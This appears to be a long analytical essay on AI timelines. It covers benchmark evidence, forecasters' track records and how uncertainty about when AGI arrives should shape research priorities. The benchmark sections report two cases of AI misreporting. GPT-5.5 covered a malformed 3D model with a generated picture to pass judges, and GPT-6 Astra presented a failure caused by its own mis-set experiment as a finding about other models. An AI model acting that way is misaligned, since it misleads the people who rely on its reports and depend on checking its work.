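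In one respect, OpenAI's faster fall in pretraining loss is better evidence than a benchmark index. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so neither nostalgebraist's explanation nor late-stage training aimed at benchmarks can account for the faster fall.

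But a backlog of human research might explain the fast progress. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before it released a model code-named Spud in about March 2026. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its researchers' accumulated ideas, and then used computing power it previously couldn't use well. That would make progress look very fast for a while even if AI had contributed nothing.

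Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published on December 4, gives gw's account some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's had kept falling, as one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't. The companies measured loss on different data, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

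Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a sudden change at the time when loss began to fall faster. In a December 5 note, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Benchmark scores can rise when this skill improves, even if loss barely changes. Kaplan similarly says that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved benchmark scores but hardly changed the loss.

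OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining has started to improve much faster. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the speedup, and it doesn't show that overall ability has been growing seven times as fast.

### What to watch for in 2027

The clearest sign of compounding growth would be a second acceleration at Anthropic without a matching increase in computing power for training or experiments. A late switch to reasoning models, a jump to a larger model and a backlog of old ideas can each speed up a company's progress once, but AI-driven research should speed it up again a year later.

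Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15, according to dprkay. If the acceleration was a temporary jump, the index should rise by closer to 15 points than 29 over the next twelve months. If the pace doubles smoothly over the year, the index should rise by about 42. After only six months, a doubling pace would put the index about three points higher than the current pace would, which is probably too small a difference to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. There may therefore be no clear answer until late 2027, when some of the forecast dates will have passed.

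A rise of about 29 points would be harder to interpret. By Cotra's reasoning, AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at a constant higher pace, because the remaining ideas get harder to find. But OpenAI kept up its faster pace after 2024 with little help from AI. Someone would have to look inside the company again to find out whether AI was sustaining the pace, ideally with permission to publish how much computing power went to experiments.

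OpenAI's loss record may give an earlier answer about its own pretraining. gw's explanation implies that loss should fall much more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of two years of human research. If loss keeps falling by at least 0.156 a year through 2027, without unusually fast growth in computing power, the backlog will no longer be a good explanation.

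## How close present systems are to general competence

If research speeds up, the time left until AGI depends on how much present systems still lack. The best systems of late 2026 can do research-level mathematics, but they fail more than half of the freelance projects in one large test and sometimes miscount the mugs in a picture. Some of these gaps are closing so fast that one or two more releases might close them. For others, especially in judgement, there is hardly any trend to extrapolate.

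### Tests with a clear right answer

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer measure much further progress.

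Models are uneven even across technical subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

For software, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs a model on many tasks and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

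1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls.

The upper end of the time-horizon curve is now very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set, but the latest models still failed relatively few tasks, which left little data on their limits. Replying to the critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, METR accepted that it could not accurately measure the 50% horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon depends more on shorter tasks, which are more plentiful.

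With so few long tasks, the method of analysis matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *How to game the METR plot* gives an older example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It failed every two-to-four-hour task, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

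Kokotajlo and colleagues still consider the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. In April, Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about a year, and that horizons were doubling every four months. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview, so reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would require 9.3 doublings. If the doubling time stayed constant, that would take until about mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028.

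A long horizon is weak evidence that a system can do work that is vaguely specified or hard to score. METR's tasks come with instructions that a newcomer can follow and a way to tell whether the result is right. Much office work has neither, because part of the job is finding out what the client or manager wants. The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which holds fairly well for coding but not for the more varied projects in the Remote Labor Index.

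### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if most of them think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

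In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were crude. About 18% of the AI submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who asked for eight minutes. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for the new model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

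Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and that a second agent criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. But Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% even after the developers extended the time limit and added software, and Fable 5.2 then more than doubled its predecessor's score. Better models therefore probably account for most of the improvement.

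People still have to judge the projects. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. Its 3D model was malformed, so it used an image generator to make a good-looking picture instead. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file, and current AI judges are bad at using 3D software.

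The same analysis found that success rates on the index did not fall as projects got longer, so a single time horizon can't describe the models' abilities. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a game in real time, which a professional can do fairly quickly.

An AI system with a perfect score might still be unable to do every remote job, because the index leaves out work that requires talking to a client or working in a team, and each brief contains everything the worker needs. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring systems to change these jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more of their time planning and checking.

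### Two curves through the same results

The index has risen quickly, but forecasts of it depend heavily on which curve one extends. Suppose the scores of 2.5% and 41.3%, thirteen months apart, are comparable. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor in each equal period. They rose from 0.026 to 0.70, about 27-fold, or one doubling every 2.7 months. On a more cautious curve, AI eliminates a constant share of its remaining failures in each period. Failures fell from 97.5% to 58.7% of projects, a drop of about 40%, so the next thirteen months would eliminate about 40% of the remaining failures.

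| Success rate | If the odds keep growing at the same rate | If AI keeps eliminating the same share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | December 2026 | March 2027 |
| 90% | September 2027 | August 2030 |
| 99% | June 2028 | July 2035 |

Both curves pass exactly through the two scores, but they are three months apart at 50%, almost three years apart at 90% and seven years apart at 99%.

The mid-2026 result favours the S-curve, which would have given about 16% in June, while the cautious curve would have given 29%. The actual score was 15.8%. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores also rose from about 5% to near-perfect without a long slowdown near the end. But the S-curve forecast depends on the last projects being the same kind of problem as the ones AI can already do. If a tenth of them need an ability that models lack, such as reacting to a game as it happens, the score could stall at 90% for years.

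The private test set has about 230 projects, so the 41.3% score also has a margin of sampling error of roughly six points either way. A target of 99% is odd, because a second freelancer probably wouldn't match the first on every project either.

### Best and reliable performance

Most benchmarks count how often a model gets a question right on one try, or whether it succeeds at least once in several. Neither gives the chance that it succeeds every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

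1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. At *p* = 0.97, a model is almost certain to succeed at least once in four tries, but has only an 89% chance of succeeding all four times. Over twenty tries, the chance of a perfect record is 54%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model can't do well by getting lucky on one wording. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 86%.

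These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are on ordinary easy questions. The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions where a failure would look absurd. But the gap between 97% and 86% remains whatever one thinks of the questions, and it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

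METR's curve shows a similar pattern for longer work. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a hundredth as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 80% reliable on four-hour tasks, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't measure reliability that high, so the ten-minute figure only illustrates the shape of the curve.

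Some unreliability is easy to fix. If errors are random, a company can run the model several times and take the most common answer. This works for a sum or a multiple-choice question, but ten different business plans have no most common answer, and repeated runs won't correct an error the model makes every time. In those cases, people have to check the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week, so human attention had become the bottleneck.

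### Seeing and controlling robots

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The gap between models and people is much larger on tests designed to be hard for AI vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. In July, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. These models are no longer the best, but *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions published in November, again found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

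Other visual skills are improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts without tools, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. Reading a chart is more useful to a paying customer than counting regions, so developers may have put more effort into it. If so, the remaining weaknesses may reflect developers' priorities as much as the limits of the design.

Robot control tests whether these abilities extend beyond text and still images. On RoboDojo Sim, a set of simulated robot tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a simulation is easier than a real kitchen, where objects slip and a mistake can break something. Still, Fable 5.2 is a general-purpose model, and such a large gain in one release is evidence against the view that these models cannot learn to act in a physical environment.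 It is much weaker evidence that they could run a robot safely in someone's home.

### Work that needs judgement

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The models may have met the easier requirements, so this does not mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every submission.

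One of Astra's mistakes, made while running a pilot experiment, is especially relevant to AI research. Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

AI systems are becoming able to do more, though. The team dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. In the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But the game has a clear way to win. In November, Hong (2026) tested the newest models on Epoch AI's tasks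 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found a similar weakness in a much more impressive performance. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thought would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. The first version was joyless, though, and the second was childish. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had noticed neither itself.

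### Which gaps matter for which milestone

People who expect AGI soon look mainly at the rate of change. If a success rate more than doubles in one release, there could be little left to do after two or three more. Those with longer timelines look at what kind of work remains. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks fits Epoch AI's results well, and LeCun can point to the visual tests. Mollick's position is in between. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition that covers most intellectual tasks done on a computer but not most whole jobs.

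Progress looks smaller in everyday use than in benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, although it scores almost twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. He recommends it for long, difficult or complex tasks. Most users would therefore notice little of the progress that matters most for automating research.

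For AI research, the important gaps are judgement and reliability over long projects. A system that mistakes an error in its own experiment for a discovery could waste a lot of computing power, and other agents might build on the error before anyone noticed. But a system doing AI research doesn't need to transcribe music or animate an advert, and it needs vision mainly for reading graphs. An AI company could therefore automate its research while its models still failed a large part of the Remote Labor Index.

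Under more demanding definitions of AGI, the other gaps are obstacles too. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so animation, music and work with clients all count, but robot control mostly doesn't. Mistakes on simple visual tasks, such as counting mugs, matter even for Legg's minimal AGI, because most people can do these tasks.

The judgement gap is the hardest to put a date on. In February, an Epoch AI researcher found that AI failed every task he tried to hand over from his own job, and by October the best models were meeting about two thirds of the requirements on a different set of tasks. That is clearly progress, but the two tests were also scored differently, so no one can extrapolate a trend from them.

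## How earlier forecasts and warnings turned out

Nobody can extrapolate how soon AI will acquire good judgement, so the credibility of any predicted date for AGI depends partly on how reliable the forecaster is. Since at least 2023, researchers have warned that the final years before AGI were close or had already begun. Most of those warnings are about dates that are still in the future. Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to check, and recently most of them have underestimated the pace of progress.

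### Warnings since 2023

In a 2023 essay, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that alignment was "not on track". He cited an estimate that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 in machine learning. He thought hardly any of the research was part of a plan that could solve the problem within five years. He argued that people would be in trouble if AGI came soon and the research didn't improve, but the essay didn't predict when AGI would come.

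In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team whose goal was "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI thought superintelligence "could arrive this decade", so the deadline was a research target rather than a prediction that AGI would come in 2027.

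The team lasted less than a year, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives had routinely refused the team's requests for extra computing power. The team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back more ambitious ideas. So nobody found out whether four years would have been enough, and the problem remains unsolved seven months before the deadline.

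Aschenbrenner, who had contributed to OpenAI's announcement, published a 165-page series called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his claim that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he reasoned that effective compute would grow a thousandfold to a millionfold in four years, and that another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could take AI from the level of a bright high-school student to that of an expert worker.

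*Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but gave no probabilities, and the phrase could mean a 15% chance or a 60% chance. *Retrospective Book Review* notes that Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI required it to do all of an AI researcher's work but not to have physical skills. That is close to the Superhuman AI Researcher that the AI Futures Project now expects in 2027. Aschenbrenner will look prescient if one arrives that year, but his wording is loose enough that he won't have been clearly wrong if none does.

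In January 2025, a post for people who work on AI safety warned that there was "a good chance we're entering crunch time". Its reasons included OpenAI's new reasoning models, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek and plans for enormous data centres. The post said there was a solid chance of AGI during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, and advised readers to heavily discount any plan that needed several years of work.

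According to the post, AI had a clear path to superhuman performance wherever answers are definitely right or wrong, as in mathematics. This was one of its more specific expectations, and it has held up well. The advice about long plans looks premature so far, because a two-year research project that began that month would be nearly finished, and no system meets the stricter definitions of AGI.

Two months later, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity was "at the threshold". He cited forecasters who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and 50% within two to five. The first of those periods ends in March 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that won't mean the forecast was wrong, because the forecasters gave that outcome a 75% chance.

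Aguirre had weaker support for the claim that the "vast majority of experts" no longer found it tenable that smarter-than-human AGI was decades away. More than a year later, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected AGI in 2050.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind. It describes a fictional company that automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. The group behind it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The group has kept unusually detailed records of its forecasts.

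The most likely year for AGI can come well before the median, because AGI could be delayed by decades but can't arrive in the past. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 5%, and spread the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2030.

The milestones also changed between updates. The table gives median dates, except in the last row.

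| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

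In December 2025, the AI Futures Project introduced a new model that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its old model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. They reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation, that second change alone brings the Automated Coder about 1.6 doublings, or six months, closer. Roughly a third of his total revision could therefore have come from his judgement of one model.

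In August, the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its dates were largely unchanged, though slightly earlier. The dates were also uncertain, with Lifland giving an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Less than three months later, the whole group moved its forecasts for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

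### The reported date of 2034

When the new model came out, news reports described it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, and TechCentral.ie reported that superintelligence was now expected in 2034.

Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, but 2034 wasn't one of his medians. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that several articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output when every setting was at its median. The project's website also displayed results from Lifland's settings by default, and journalists mistook them for Kokotajlo's view. The 2034 figure probably came from that display.

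The median forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI changed much less. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, whereas comparing 2027 with 2034 would have suggested a delay of seven years. Ten months later the headlines had reversed, and Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

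A fixed habit of predicting AGI in five years doesn't explain how Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed. Between 2018 and 2022, his median moved from roughly 2070 to 2027. For a while after that, AGI did stay about the same distance away in his forecasts, as sceptics often complain it always does. His median was about four and a half years off in December 2022 and nearly five years off in January 2026, when it was the end of 2030. During 2026 it came much closer again.

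### How closely events followed the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They scored each quantitative prediction by pace, where 100% means the quantity was changing exactly as fast as the scenario described. They estimated an overall pace of about 65% and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

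Individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario for the same date. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean pace rose to 75%, but they considered this a worse measure.

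The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters themselves graded progress at only 17% of what they had predicted for how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to the scenario. One of them replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. That is reasonable evidence that customers find the models useful, but it doesn't address how much AI speeds up research.

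A preliminary update in July raised the pace to about 75%, and the August review gave 70 to 90%. Part of this rise may be because the group had by August stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow. The August review also found clear misses: China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, and AI was less prominent in public opinion than in the scenario.

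Kokotajlo used the grading to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates assume that the pace so far will continue through the part of the scenario where AI takes over research, an assumption that has not yet been tested.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress, previously the weakest part of the grade, was five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. In December 2025 they had moved their dates later partly because they expected AI to speed up progress less, so METR's figures, if correct, removed one of the main reasons for the later dates.

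The estimate went from far behind schedule to ahead of it within nine months, which may reflect better measurement as much as real change. Either result could be badly wrong, because the February grade relied on the group's rough estimate of research speed-up and the November figure relies on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI.

### Greenblatt's longer timelines

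Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also moved his dates later in 2025. At the start of the year, he gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research by the start of 2029. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered his estimate to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt thought AI was still progressing. Time horizons on METR's tasks had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had thought an even bigger jump plausible, perhaps to eight-hour tasks at 50% reliability by August. When that didn't happen, he expected doublings about every 170 days, which would put two-week tasks within reach around the start of 2028. He also thought full automation of research might come long after that.

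By March 2026, parts of the earlier forecast looked too slow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon for easily checked programming tasks between a month and several years. This doesn't directly refute the forecast, because these tasks suit AI much better than METR's broader set and the horizon at 90% reliability was far shorter. But by April, Kokotajlo was also estimating that the horizon on METR's tasks doubled every four months, or three times a year instead of Greenblatt's two.

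Kokotajlo gave his end-of-2029 median in August 2025 after a conversation with Greenblatt, so the two men's delays were not independent evidence. Both pushed their forecasts back because AI progress that summer was slower than they had expected, but within eight months the data supported earlier dates.

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is the next of these dates to arrive. In an assessment for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected that prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. He guessed that in early 2027 AI would be making research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast. Thomas Kwa's estimate suggests that the speedup from coding agents at Anthropic had already passed that level in mid-2026. Greenblatt could therefore be right that Anthropic's prediction will prove false and still have underestimated the progress towards powerful AI.

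### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He looked at superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and his own predictions, using benchmark scores, company revenue and a few other measures. Some of the largest misses were these:

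| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
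| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly expected advances a little too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that something they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he often predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score may be much closer to a high one than it looks.

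The scoring has several limits. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and some of the early ones were informal remarks rather than predictions with stated odds. Most of the quantities depend on how good the leading models are, so one unexpectedly strong year makes nearly all the forecasts look too slow at once. The rule for company leaders is also lenient, counting a prediction as good even if the event took three times as long as promised.

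Almost all forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026, but forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Forecasts were also close on several other tests, although respondents underestimated progress on the cybersecurity test Cybench by 20 percentage points. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and the best model reached 81%.

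Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now. Anyone who responded to their underestimates of benchmark progress by expecting everything to happen sooner would have been wrong about these effects.

### What follows for the present claim

The lack of AGI since these warnings is weak evidence against the claim that it is only a few models away. Four to six generations of leading models have probably come out since the "crunch time" post, but none of the warnings included a prediction that the next model would be AGI, and most of the dates in them are still to come.

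A history of premature warnings is mainly a reason to give a new warning less weight. Suppose that before hearing the November forecast, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027. If the forecasters would be twice as likely to predict 2027 when it is true as when it is false, the forecast should raise that chance to about 46%. If they would predict 2027 whether or not it is true, the chance stays at 30% rather than falling. Evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement, such as test scores, keeps its full weight.

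The AI Futures Project spent most of 2025 moving its dates later, so it doesn't predict early dates regardless of evidence. It is more likely to react to evidence too slowly and then abruptly. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to guess which way their next revision will go. All three updates since January 2026 moved the dates earlier, which would have a one-in-eight chance of happening if each update were equally likely to go either way. That is only a mild sign of slowness, but Mowshowitz thinks many other people also should have revised their dates months before METR's report. Patel, who in late 2025 expected AGI within a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

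Past underestimates of AI progress support the claim that the last systems before AGI are already being built, but more strongly for work that a computer can check than for open-ended work. Forecasts of checkable work based on the older, slower trend have done badly, as have experts' predictions that famous mathematical problems would take decades. Whether those experts' dates for AGI are also too late depends on progress in open-ended work, for which Todd's comparison has hardly any results.

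Todd's rule also gives a rough way to adjust company leaders' predictions. In October, Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. If it takes one to three times as long as he predicted, AGI would arrive two to nine years after his prediction, between late 2028 and late 2035. But Todd based the rule on predictions over much shorter periods, and a leader who predicts a benchmark result a few months too early could predict AGI decades too early.

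## How an uncertain deadline changes the value of research

No forecaster has a good enough record to settle when AGI will arrive, but researchers still have to choose what to work on. A project that would be ideal if AGI came in 2027 might be nearly worthless if it came in 2045, and vice versa. Researchers should therefore base their choice on what each project would achieve for every plausible arrival date.

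### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Two Oxford researchers worked out much of the reasoning about when to do this research about a decade ago, when AI experts typically expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called one main reason to postpone work "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that developers are building a different kind, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

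Christiano's limit on the value of waiting is 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of guessing AGI's design correctly. Ignorance of the design could therefore explain Ord's tenfold loss only if that chance was 10% or less. But Ord also counted other losses, such as doing by hand what later tools would make easy.

Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens, and a researcher who learns a skill early can use it for longer. Building a movement can matter even more, since Ord thought an hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin, so extra people can't make up for a late start.

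Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on recruiting, training and working out priorities, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

That decade ended in 2024. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord now gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem than it was in 2014, because researchers can study systems that may resemble AGI, but it remains serious for anyone who thinks, as LeCun does, that AGI will need a different kind of system.

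### Why early work can count for more

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do direct research sooner. Many people, including some who are now children, could help prepare for AGI that arrives in 2045, but only people who are already working, or can start very soon, could help if it arrives in 2027. If extra work has diminishing returns, an hour of research matters more if AGI arrives early, because fewer other hours will go into preparing for it.

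To put a size on this, suppose nobody knows whether a problem will take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. Cotton-Barratt then expects the chance of success to rise with the logarithm of total work, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which makes a single extra year ten times as valuable in the smaller effort. The value of a little more work on a problem is then proportional to

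*p* × *n* / *r*,

where *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant present work is to it, and *r* is all the work that it will ever receive before someone needs the answer.

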